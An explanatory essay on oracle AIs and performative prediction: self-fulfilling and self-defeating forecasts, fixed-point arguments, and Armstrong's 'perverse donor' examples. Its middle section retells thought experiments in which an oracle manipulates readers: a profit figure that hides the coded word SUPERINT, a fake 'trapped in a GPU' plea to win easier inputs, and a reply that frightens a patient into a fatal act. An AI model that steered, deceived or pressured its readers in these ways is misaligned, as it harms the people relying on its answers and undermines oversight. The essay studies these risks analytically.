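# Oracle AIs whose answers come true because people read them

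## What is an oracle AI, and how can an answer make itself true?

An oracle AI is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. It doesn't move money, control machinery or send messages on its own initiative. An answer has an effect only when a reader, meaning a person or another AI system that sees the answer, acts on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning.

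Interest in oracles grew out of a worry about machines far more capable than people. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) started from the concern that such a machine would have great power to direct the future and that its goals might be flawed. Getting the goals right in general had proved considerably harder than researchers expected. A machine that only answers questions seemed to offer some of the benefit at less risk, because a person can check each answer and decide whether to act on it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

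Yoshua Bengio and colleagues now pursue a version of this idea called "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions and has no aims of its own. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes the hope behind such designs: goal-directed machines are dangerous because they may develop the goal of changing the world, and a system that only states its beliefs should never develop that goal.

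People consult an oracle to decide what to do. Once they act on its answer, the answer is one of the causes of what happens next, and sometimes of the event it describes. This is true whatever the machine's goals are. Machine-learning researchers call this influence performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I promise".

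### Three things that can happen to a prediction

Suppose the answer to a question is a number, such as the probability of some event. If the oracle announces p and people read it, the outcome is f(p), where f is called the reaction function. When p is a probability, f(p) is the event's actual chance of happening after people read p. The unannounced outcome is what would have happened if nobody had read any answer.

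A prediction is self-confirming when it is still correct after people have read it, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. The definition doesn't require the announcement to have any effect. Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. For the comet, f is constant, because the comet returns on the same date whatever date astronomers announce. A self-confirming prediction of this kind is harmless for the present problem, because it would have been correct even if nobody had read it.

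A self-fulfilling prediction is a self-confirming prediction that comes true because people read it, and would otherwise have been false. For example, an oracle tells a teacher that a pupil who would otherwise have earned average marks will come top of the class. The teacher then gives the pupil harder work and more encouragement, and the pupil comes top. The prediction is as accurate as the comet forecast, and in this case the result is good.

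A self-defeating prediction becomes false because people read it. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, the main road from a concert is partly blocked, and a navigation service predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way home. So many drivers then take the country road that it jams. Some predictions are made in the hope that they will fail. For example, some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can spend extra effort on them.

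Cases like the comet and the pupil can be hard to tell apart in practice, even though the distinction is clear in theory. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) proposes asking whether the outcome would have changed if the believer had held a different belief. For example, if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, would the pupil's marks have been mediocre? Merton's definition required the original belief to be false. Biggs loosens this to "false or arbitrary", because in some cases there is no fact beforehand that could make the belief false. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is unclear whether the crowd was violent at the outset, but it may still be clear that it would have dispersed if the police had held off.

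Biggs adds a second requirement, that at least some of the people involved mistake the order of events and think the belief merely reflected reality. Merton had already noticed this mistake, writing that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Much the same difficulty arises with oracles. A list of past forecasts and their outcomes shows f only at the values the oracle announced, but Biggs's test needs f at the values it did not announce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that an observer who sees a forecasting program's predictions match outcomes may conclude that the program is very good and has no influence on events, when it is in fact steering them.

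### The older argument about public forecasts

Economists and sociologists were arguing about forecasts that affect their own outcomes decades before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, discussed the problem in a 1928 thesis, when many of his contemporaries hoped to predict the economy with new statistical methods. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, summarise his objection that a forecast published with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes the outcome and makes the forecast invalid. Morgenstern thought this difficulty separated predictions about society from predictions about nature.

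He made a related argument in 1935 against economic theories in which everybody foresees everything. In passages that *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates, he said that each person would have to know how their own actions and everyone else's affect prices, and how their own future behaviour will affect other people's. He called unlimited foresight, as a premise for such theories, "completely nonsensical". An oracle that answers in public needs much of this knowledge, because it has to predict its readers as well as the world they act on.

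Merton's essay gives the most famous example, a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing and can quickly turn a large part of its assets into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails. In terms of the reaction function, there are two self-confirming predictions about the bank. "The bank will survive" comes true if the depositors hear it and believe it, and so does "the bank will fail". Only the second is self-fulfilling, because the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton mentioned the opposite case, which he called a "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

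The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle warns Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the infant Oedipus, who grows up not knowing who his father is and later kills him in a quarrel without recognizing him. Popper explains in *Unended Quest* that he chose the name because the oracle played such an important part in the events that fulfilled its prophecy. For a time he shared Morgenstern's view that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he gave this up because in biology too, expectations often help to bring about what is expected.

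Economists gave two formal answers to Morgenstern's pessimism in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which the people affected don't hear, from public ones, which can change events. They asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. Their main case was the price of a commodity whose producers hear a price forecast before deciding how much to supply. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where a forecast may draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect).

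An invented example illustrates their reply. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if no forecast were published, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.2 points to the candidate's share. If a pollster publishes the private prediction of 52%, the candidate gets 52.4% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster allows for this bandwagon effect and publishes 52.5%, the forecast is right. With an underdog effect of the same strength, which would reduce the candidate's share instead, the accurate forecast is about 51.7%. Morgenstern was correct that publishing a forecast changes the result, but a published forecast can still be accurate.

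### Why a correct answer usually exists

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general argument as a drawing in a square. The bottom edge shows the number announced, from 0 to 1, and the left edge shows the outcome, also from 0 to 1. The outcome equals the announcement at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function, which gives the outcome for each announcement, is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal because no outcome can be below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because no outcome can be above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the announcement at that point is self-confirming.

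Let h(p) = f(p) − p. Then h(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and h(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since h is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that h(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p. For forecasts made up of several numbers, the 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The argument also covers many situations that look self-defeating. For example, the concert-goers' country road might take 40 minutes if the service announces 10, because everyone uses it, and 10 minutes if the service announces 40, because nobody does. If the actual time falls steadily as the announced time rises, so that f(p) = 50 − p, an announcement of 25 minutes comes true. Grunberg later likewise concluded in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would have been correct.

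Without continuity, though, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the announced chance of failure is 0.5 or more, that the rescue always succeeds, and that without it the bank is certain to fail. Then f(p) = 1 for every p below 0.5, and f(p) = 0 for every p from 0.5 upwards. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so every announcement is wrong by at least 0.5. Policies with a threshold are common enough for this to matter in practice.

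Perdomo's theorem applies even when f jumps, because it lets the forecaster choose at random. It does require outcomes to lie in a bounded range. In the bank example, the forecaster could announce 0.49 on about half of all such occasions and 0.50 on the rest. Banks would fail about half the time, and the average forecast would be about one half, so the forecasts would pass a test too coarse to distinguish 0.49 from 0.50. But each single forecast would still be badly wrong about what followed it.

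Even when a correct announcement exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function f, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A change in credibility changes f and so changes the number to announce. Perdomo's paper shows that a learning program can find suitable random forecasts efficiently from repeated trials, without knowing f in advance. That helps with loans or exam results, where there are many similar cases, but much less with a question that someone asks once. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of trade under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction for a whole economy may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster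 relies on a very narrow class of data.

### When several answers are correct

The 1954 argument shows that the curve meets the diagonal at least once, but it sets no upper limit. How often they meet depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. A higher forecast of traffic leads to less traffic, so the reaction curve slopes downwards and can cross the rising diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Their curve slopes upwards and may cross the diagonal several times.

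Heitzig's example is of the second sort. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig supposes that an announcement of 0.1 makes 0.1 the true chance of success, that 0.9 makes itself true in the same way, and that 0.8 does so as well, though precariously. He supplies an explicit curve with these properties:

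f(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36)

Between 0 and 1, the long product is zero only at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those are the only self-confirming answers. The formula gives the following values at a few points.

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance once people have read it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
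| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Heitzig sets the chance of success at 0.4 if the oracle gives no information. An oracle that reports this number is wrong as soon as the founder and her investors read it, because it discourages them and the chance falls to 0.31. None of the three correct answers equals 0.4, so each would have been false if nobody had read it, which makes all three self-fulfilling.

Which one should the oracle announce? An instruction to be correct does not settle the matter, since 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy it perfectly. More knowledge of the company or its market does not settle it either, because the curve already includes everything there is to know. Yet the founder has one chance in ten under one answer and nine in ten under another. As Heitzig puts it, an oracle that picks any of them is making a decision about her world on grounds the question never supplied. His concern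 is with the rule that does the picking, which a capable system could learn to bend towards outcomes it favours. (A common accuracy score would rate 0.1 and 0.9 equally and 0.8 lower, and Heitzig's own proposal is for the oracle to report a set of values.)

The answer 0.8 is unstable because the slope of the curve there is about 1.17, so an announcement that is off by a small amount e produces an outcome that is off by about 1.17e. This hardly matters in a single round, where announcing 0.79 produces 0.788. But if the oracle answers the same question every month, each time announcing the chance that its previous answer produced, a small gap from 0.8 widens by about a sixth each month. Announcements that start at 0.70 fall to 0.67, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.53, and eventually settle near 0.1. Announcements that start slightly above 0.8 climb towards 0.9. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are about 0.49 and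 0.79, both less than 1, so small errors shrink each round. Heitzig therefore describes 0.8 as a threshold between two basins, the ranges of starting announcements that lead to 0.1 and to 0.9.

The high answers are fragile because the curve rises above the diagonal by less than half a percentage point between 0.8 and 0.9. If the oracle had overestimated its readers' enthusiasm, and every outcome were half a point lower than the formula gives, the curve would stay below the diagonal there. Then 0.8 and 0.9 would no longer be self-confirming, and the only correct answer would be about 0.09.

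The answer that monthly revision settles on depends on the starting answer, so the method isn't neutral, even though no one prefers one answer to another at any stage. If the oracle begins with 0.4, the chance of success before it gave any information, its later announcements are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, and they settle at 0.1.

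## What happens in the stories of oracles that manipulate their readers?

The founder in Heitzig's example gets a bare number from her oracle. Other stories also start with an ordinary question, often about money, but the answer may be a single word, a very long number or a whole message. All are thought experiments, and their authors chose details that make a mechanism easy to see, so how vivid a story is doesn't show how likely it is.

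An early version of this worry appears in a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*. The participants were arguing about whether a "tool", an AI system that reports a plan to a person, is safer than an "agent", which carries the plan out. One of them argued that an oracle is dangerous because it has a built-in drive to issue the predictions most likely to be correct and, if it is powerful, can accurately model the effect of issuing each one. The participant concluded that such an oracle would issue powerfully self-fulfilling prophecies "without regard for human values".

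An oracle can influence its readers by changing what they expect, pointing them to a plan, hiding instructions in its answer, pleading with them, or threatening them.

### Changing what people expect

Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts that prices will rise and sell when it predicts that they will fall, so either prediction makes itself come true. The oracle doesn't have to want either result, and it needs almost no freedom of wording, since answering "up" or "down" is enough as long as the oracle is well known.

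In real prediction markets, people bet on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Some of these markets are about whether a particular person will find a romantic partner or a research partner. A high probability suggests that the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could influence whether potential partners get in touch.

The stock market story is less certain than it looks, because an influential oracle's predictions can defeat themselves. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely this is. It depends largely on what exactly the oracle predicts. Suppose the oracle announces on Monday that a share now priced at $100 will close at $110 on Friday. Traders who believe this will buy at any price below $110, so the price jumps to about $110 at once and is still there on Friday if they still believe the forecast.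 Now suppose the oracle instead makes an equally optimistic forecast, that the share will gain 10% between Tuesday morning and Friday. Traders who believe this buy on Monday, so the price jumps that day, which leaves no gain to make from Tuesday and makes the forecast false.

A self-confirming forecast can also be far from what would have happened without it, even when everyone behaves normally. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers respond to an oracle. Each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been with no forecast, plus 60% of what the oracle predicts. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it actually makes 7.8. If the oracle predicts 7.8, it makes 8.88. The only self-confirming forecast for this company is 10.5, which is 75% more than it would have made with no forecast.

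Forecasts about individuals can have the same effect. *Predictors as Agents*, by the pseudonymous interstice (2019), describes two coworkers at an AI laboratory, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the laboratory's prediction system what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him in public, he takes this as proof and spreads rumours about her, so she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong about her and makes peace, so she supports him. The story is plausible because Bob is already looking for a reason either to attack Alice or to make peace with her.

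In one of the company stories, the owner of a company worth a million dollars, with a yearly profit of $100,000, asks an AI system to predict next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner assumes the system has foreseen some major problem, decides the work is useless, and closes the company to try a different line of business. The company then makes no profit, as predicted. If the answer had been $100,000, the owner would presumably have carried on, and that prediction would have been about right too.

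The least convincing part of the story is that the owner gives up. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, people respond in proportion to a forecast, and a company that would have made a profit of 6 still makes 4.2 when the forecast is zero. A forecast of zero comes true only if the reader reacts much more abruptly than the model assumes. The owner of a profitable business seems more likely to ask what the problem is. The story is easier to believe if the company's lenders also see the answer, because they can close the company by withdrawing credit, much as the depositors closed Merton's bank.

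### Pointing to a plan

Suppose the oracle instead predicts that the same owner's company will make a profit of ten million dollars, ten times what the company is worth. Surprised, the owner searches the company's projects for an explanation. Most are solid and dull, but one is a gamble with a huge possible reward. The owner reasons that only this project could produce such a profit, cancels the others and puts all the money into it. With the extra funding, the project succeeds and the company makes ten million dollars.

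The answer is only a number, without a plan. It helps the owner in the same way that the answer at the back of a mathematics textbook helps a student, who has a better idea of where to look after learning that a solution exists and how large it is. The oracle needs no more freedom to choose its words than it needed to predict zero. But the number helps only if the company happens to have a project of this kind and the owner can identify it from the size of the figure alone.

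A correct forecast could also conceal a bad bet. Suppose the project has a one in five chance of bringing in $50 million and otherwise brings in nothing. The expected profit is then $10 million, but four times in five the owner is ruined. If the oracle's designers grade it by how close each forecast comes to the result, zero is the safer answer, because if it leads the company to close, the profit will be zero.

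In the solar cell story, the readers decide how they will respond before they see the answer. Developers train the system by hiding parts of a file and having it predict what is missing. Engineers ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then give it journal articles about whichever material it names so that it can answer more detailed questions later. Suppose the options are pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite tend to be strange and implausible while those about hematite are clear. If the system scores each completion partly by how coherent everything after it would be, it may answer "hematite", because the hematite articles will be easier to predict.

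This one-word answer is not self-confirming, because it does nothing to make hematite a good material for solar cells. The system's later predictions about the words in the articles are the ones that come true. The engineers could spend years on the wrong material while the system's accuracy improved.

The preference for hematite is a mistake in reasoning, because the difficulty of predicting articles about pyrite is no evidence against pyrite. A program could naturally make this mistake, though. Suppose the system estimates a probability of 80% for pyrite and 20% for hematite. By its estimates, any of 500 articles could follow "pyrite", all equally likely, so each combination of "pyrite" and a particular article has a probability of 0.16%. Only one article could follow "hematite", so that combination has a probability of 20%. A program that looks for the single most likely sequence will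 choose hematite. If it chose at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, it would name pyrite four times in five.

Steven Byrnes first wrote about this worry in 2019. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021), he described the error as a kind of backwards inference, in which a system judges a cause less likely because its consequences seem implausible, when it should judge the consequences more likely. He had once thought the problem very important, but for the systems he had in mind by 2021, he considered it one of many ordinary reasoning errors and expected it to fade as a system learned to monitor its own thinking.

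### Hiding instructions in the answer

Another possible answer to the question about profit is £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and replacing each number with the letter at that place in the alphabet gives SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, and builds one. In the story, the superintelligence makes the company exactly that profit, so the forecast is correct, but bad things happen afterwards.

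The oracle doesn't have to want a superintelligence to exist. If it can work out what would follow from each figure it might announce, and it is searching for figures that come true, this one could look better than all the others. An ordinary profit forecast is only roughly right, because business is uncertain. A superintelligence with the aim of making a particular sum could get it right to the penny. (The danger takes a different form if some other AI wrote the hidden message.)

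The owner's part in this is hard to believe. An absurdly large figure might prompt someone to look for a code, but the 14 digits can be read as letters in 40 ways, only one of which is SUPERINT. Even an owner who finds it learns nothing about how to build such a machine, or how to make it aim at this sum. The oracle must also have far more freedom in choosing its answer than the forecasts of zero and ten million require. Fourteen digits carry about as much information as 47 yes-or-no answers. If the company's accountants asked for a forecast to the nearest million, the oracle could announce only £192,117 million, which spells SUQ instead of SUPERINT.

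### Pleading and threatening

In another story, the system that fills gaps in files has to complete the sentence "Today, the EU passed a law" while somebody watches its guesses. It writes "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI systems) and adds that it will suffer horrible torture unless its next input is 0. The watcher takes pity on it and enters zeros. The plea was a very poor guess at the rest of the sentence, but the system can now keep predicting 0 and be right every time.

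Some invented numbers show when the plea would improve the system's score. Suppose the system loses one point for each wrong character and its score covers a long stretch of text. The full plea is 80 characters long, and nearly all of them will be wrong. If the system normally gets a quarter of its characters wrong, it loses about 60 extra points on the plea and saves a quarter of a point on each zero afterwards. It breaks even after 240 zeros if the plea is certain to work, or after 24,000 if only one watcher in a hundred would give in. In a very confusing file, where the system gets three characters in four wrong anyway, a plea that is certain to work breaks even after 27 zeros. That fits the original story, whose author thought the trick most likely in the middle of a file for which the system has no plausible innocent guess.

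The system must accept errors now in return for easier predictions later, and must somehow have worked out that a person is watching. It need not be suffering or want to escape. If its developers score each character separately, with no credit for what comes afterwards, the plea only worsens its score. People might well be disturbed by such a message, but they seem more likely to fetch a colleague or switch the machine off than to type zeros for an afternoon.

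An oracle can manipulate its reader through fear as well as pity. In the 2012 discussion, one participant imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that he won't get rid of it, that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. Terrified, the patient makes a clumsy attempt to kill himself and dies in terrible pain. His death meets his original request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

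Another participant objected that the reply is wrong by its own standard, because if death counts as getting rid of the disease, then "You won't" is false. The story's author answered that the reply was technically correct and took little effort. Without its first sentence, the reply would not contradict itself, but it would only be a forecast and would no longer tell the patient how to do anything. Only a careless grader would give the oracle credit for it.

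The most extreme story comes from interstice, who suggested that a vastly superhuman predictor might find a speech that makes its hearers repeat it and then kill themselves, or behave in some other highly predictable way. interstice concedes that it's unclear whether such a speech exists. The other stories don't settle this, because in each of them the reader has a recognisable reason to act.

### How much wording each story needs

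| Story | How the text works | Wording needed | Must the oracle want anything? | Least plausible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Changes expectations | "Up" or "down" | No | The price stays where the forecast put it |
| Zero profit | Changes expectations | One number | No | The owner closes a profitable company without asking why |
| Ten million | Points to a plan | One number | No, but it must foresee the owner's response | The owner picks the right project from the figure alone |
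| Solar cell | Names the subject of a plan already agreed | One word | No, a faulty search is enough | A capable system keeps making the same error |
| SUPERINT | Hides an instruction | A 14-digit number | No, but it must search for answers that come true | The owner manages to build a superintelligence |
| GPU plea | Pleads and threatens | A sentence or two | Yes, easier inputs later | The watcher keeps entering zeros |
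| Patient | Frightens | A sentence or two | Yes, a cheap result that counts as correct | The grader accepts the reply as a cure |

Designers can restrict an oracle's bandwidth, the number of different answers it can give. In the tightest version that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss, the oracle may answer only "yes" or "no". A looser version allows any message shorter than the shortest dangerous one, provided someone can work out how long that is. They warn that two short messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

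A tight limit on answer length would stop the plea, the threat and the coded profit figure, but not the stock market story, where one word is enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for such an oracle are those where it can make an unlikely possibility likely just by giving it as the answer. The stories with the shortest answers also require the least unusual behaviour from readers, since people do sell shares when they expect a fall and do treat a colleague worse when they expect betrayal.

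Giving an oracle more freedom of wording can even protect readers. The forecast of zero profit works because it is so short. A fuller version would say that the profit will be zero because the owner is about to read this forecast and close the company, and few owners would close the company after reading that. Maxwell (2019) argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that if a forecast is detailed enough, people can see how it would come true and may be able to avoid a result they don't want.

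Hudson and Treutlein use a similar argument to suggest that self-confirming answers will usually look good to their readers. If an oracle predicts that its readers will do something that turns out badly for them, they won't do it, and the prediction fails. Hudson and Treutlein allow two exceptions. Readers may not realise that their action causes the bad result, as when the owner believes that the company was doomed anyway. Or the action may be sensible for each person even though it hurts everyone, as when investors sell because they expect others to sell. The patient's story fits neither exception well. He can see what his action will do to him, so the story works only if he is too frightened to think.

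The argument is less reassuring when an answer looks good. The coded figure is a forecast of enormous profit, and the person who would have to reject it would also collect the money. Hudson and Treutlein think the oracle would have no reason to make an answer look better than necessary to get its readers to go along, which limits the deception but doesn't prevent it.

### Accident, selection and composition

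These stories also differ in how the oracle arrived at its answer. An answer may just happen to be self-fulfilling. Byrnes gives an example in which nobody asks the system for advice. A program learns to predict share prices, and people secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy the share, and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting on falls. Its predictions of a rise therefore seldom fail, while its predictions of a fall often do, and over time it learns to stop predicting falls. It learns this from records in which shares mostly go up, without aiming to influence the market. Byrnes thought this was probably dangerous, though he couldn't think of a resulting catastrophe that didn't sound far-fetched.

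Maxwell describes a similar accident, in which an imaginary forecasting machine keeps looking for errors in its predictions until it settles on a self-confirming one.

Selection requires something more. The oracle compares several answers and prefers one because of what will happen after people read it. Hudson and Treutlein suppose that an announcement of "80% chance of A, 20% chance of B" would make itself true, and that "30% chance of A, 70% chance of B" would too. An oracle that tries to maximise its expected score will choose the first, because the outcome is then more predictable. An oracle that merely reports its honest estimates has no reason to prefer either and must settle the matter in some other way. They call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its prediction into account when choosing it, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. (Researchers disagree about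 whether training for accuracy would produce this kind of selection, and interstice later withdrew an argument that it would.)

An oracle that composes its answer goes further, because it also shapes the text for its effect on the reader. The participant who invented the patient said that a simple tool looks for the cheapest treatment. A tool that can predict its reader's reactions, the participant argued, might instead look for the cheapest combination of a treatment and a way of reporting it, and some of the cheapest combinations work only through the report. Another participant replied that an ordinary tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, unless somebody specifically programmed it to do otherwise. An oracle with only two permitted answers has little room to compose anything.

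The same words can come from any of these processes. The forecast of zero profit might be an accident, if the oracle misread the accounts and the owner believed the forecast. It might be a selection, if the oracle compared zero with $100,000 and found a closed company easier to predict. Or the oracle might have composed it, leaving out any explanation because an owner who knew the reason would have tried to fix the problem. In each case the owner reads "zero" and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. Even the plea from the GPU could have an innocent origin. Jokes about a worker trapped in a fortune cookie factory are common, and a system trained on human writing might produce one without taking any reader into account.

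## Can a self-confirming prediction be arbitrarily bad?

When the owner reads a forecast of zero profit and closes a healthy company, the forecast comes true, but nobody wanted that result. In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, meaning that however bad a result someone names, there is a possible situation in which the only correct prediction leads to a result at least that bad.

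His argument has three premises. First, an oracle that continues a series of past results, or whose designers reward it for being right, will settle on a self-confirming answer. Second, which answers are self-confirming depends on how people react to each possible announcement. Third, people's reactions to an announcement need not be related to what they would have done without one. If all three are true, the correct answer could be any outcome, including a terrible one. The first premise is disputed. The other two are easier to check, and a story about a cheque is enough to illustrate them.

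### The donor who undercuts every prediction

A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. The only correct prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing.

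A more generous donor adds £1 to whatever the charity predicts, up to the maximum, so the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The original cheque was the same in both cases and doesn't affect either answer. If the range were wider, the correct answer would be more extreme. For example, if the donor were also a regulator who could fine the charity, the undercutting rule would lead to the largest possible fine. The size of the adjustment makes no difference, so a donor who subtracts a penny also ends up giving nothing.

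One commenter asked why the charity's number counts as a prediction at all, since anyone facing the first donor should just name the highest amount. Armstrong agreed that this is the obvious choice for somebody who wants money, but his example is about somebody who wants to be accurate. Predicting £2,000,000 would bring the charity £1,999,999, so a charity that insisted on an exactly correct prediction would give up almost two million pounds to avoid an error of £1.

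The size of the adjustment does affect how long an oracle takes to reach zero. Suppose an oracle regularly meets such donors and always announces what the last one gave. Starting from £1,000,000, its prediction reaches zero after a million donors if each gives £1 less than predicted, and after a hundred million if each gives a penny less.

In a similar example from game theory, two players each name an amount up to £1,000,000. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p. Each player gains by naming a penny less than the other, so the only stable result is that both name zero and get nothing. Two sensible people would presumably still name something close to £1,000,000, so a stable point far from where people start may be a poor guide to what they will do.

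With a small change to the rules, there is no correct prediction. Suppose the generous donor adds £1 to predictions up to £1,999,999 but gives nothing if the prediction is higher. Predictions up to that limit are then £1 too low, and those above it are more than £1,999,999 too high. A commenter pointed out that an oracle could still prefer the predictions with the smaller error. The same commenter suggested a donor who adds £1 to predictions below £1,000,000 and subtracts £1 from all others, which makes every prediction wrong by exactly £1. In both cases the reaction function jumps over the diagonal, as it did when the government rescued banks.

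Another commenter asked why jumps should matter when money already comes in whole pennies. Armstrong replied that a smooth curve models a reality that moves in small steps, and that rounding does little harm unless the curve is extremely steep. For example, if the slope is at most 1, rounding a self-confirming figure to the nearest penny changes both the figure and the outcome by at most half a penny each.

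### Would rougher predictions help?

The donor's trap depends on an error of £1, so a natural response is to ask for less precision. If any prediction within £1 of the gift counts as correct, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 is acceptable. Their average is £1,000,000, which is what the donor would have given anyway.

Armstrong replies that this is a coincidence. The same predictions would have been acceptable if the donor had started with a cheque for any other amount. Predictions also don't all have to be equally close. Suppose the donor subtracts £1 from predictions between £200,000 and £300,000 and £2 from all others. Apart from predictions of £1 or less, only those in that band are now within £1, and the band has nothing to do with the original cheque.

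He is right that a tolerance for error doesn't lead an oracle back to the unannounced outcome, but it does make the trap avoidable. With a tolerance of £2, £1,000,000 is an acceptable prediction again, and an oracle with some other reason to stay close to the original cheque could announce it.

### Why any outcome can be the only correct one

The donors' rules put the correct answer at one end of the range. A slightly different rule can put it anywhere. Let z be any possible outcome, and let k be a small positive number such as 0.01. Suppose people react to the announcement p so that

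f(p) = p + k(z − p).

With k = 0.01, the outcome is the announced value p moved one hundredth of the way towards z. A prediction is self-confirming when f(p) = p, which means k(z − p) = 0. Since k is not zero, z is the only self-confirming prediction. The function has no jumps, and the outcome always lies between p and z, so it stays within the range of possible outcomes.

This proof doesn't use d, the outcome when nothing is announced. The function f gives the outcome after each announcement, so we can't infer anything about d, even from all of f, unless we also know something about the readers.

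Suppose unemployment would be 5% if nobody published a forecast, and let z be 40%. With k = 0.01, a forecast of 5% leads to unemployment of 5.35%, a forecast of 20% leads to 20.2%, and only a forecast of 40% is exactly right. If an oracle always announces the latest figure, its forecast will be halfway from 5% to 40% after 69 rounds.

The proof is mathematically sound, but it assumes very strange readers, who will bring about almost anything an oracle tells them to expect. Employers who respond to a forecast of 20% unemployment by producing 20.2% would also respond to a forecast of 2% by producing 2.38%.

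*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem about probabilities. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest forecast, provided the forecast has no influence on events. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that probability as its only self-confirming forecast, even though the outcome always changes by less than the forecast does. But some other forecast earns a better expected score in that case, so an oracle that maximizes only its expected score would not announce the self-confirming one. This is a problem for Armstrong's first premise.

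### How far the correct answer can move

To see what limits the damage, it helps to separate two effects of an announcement. Write the reaction function as

f(p) = d + b(p − d) + e.

Here e is a fixed push, the change that results from announcing d itself. The number b is the share of any further change in the announcement that readers pass on to the outcome. If the oracle raises its forecast by 10 and b is 0.5, the outcome rises by 5. Setting f(p) = p gives (1 − b)(p − d) = e. So, unless b is exactly 1, the self-confirming value is

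p = d + e/(1 − b).

The table gives this value when the unannounced outcome is 100 and the push is 1.

| Share passed on, b | Self-confirming value |
|---|---|
| −1 | 100.5 |
| 0 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,100 |

The same push has very different results because the oracle has to allow for people's reactions to its corrections. With b = 0.9, announcing 100 leads to 101, announcing 101 leads to 101.9, and announcing 101.9 leads to 102.71. The corrections are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10.

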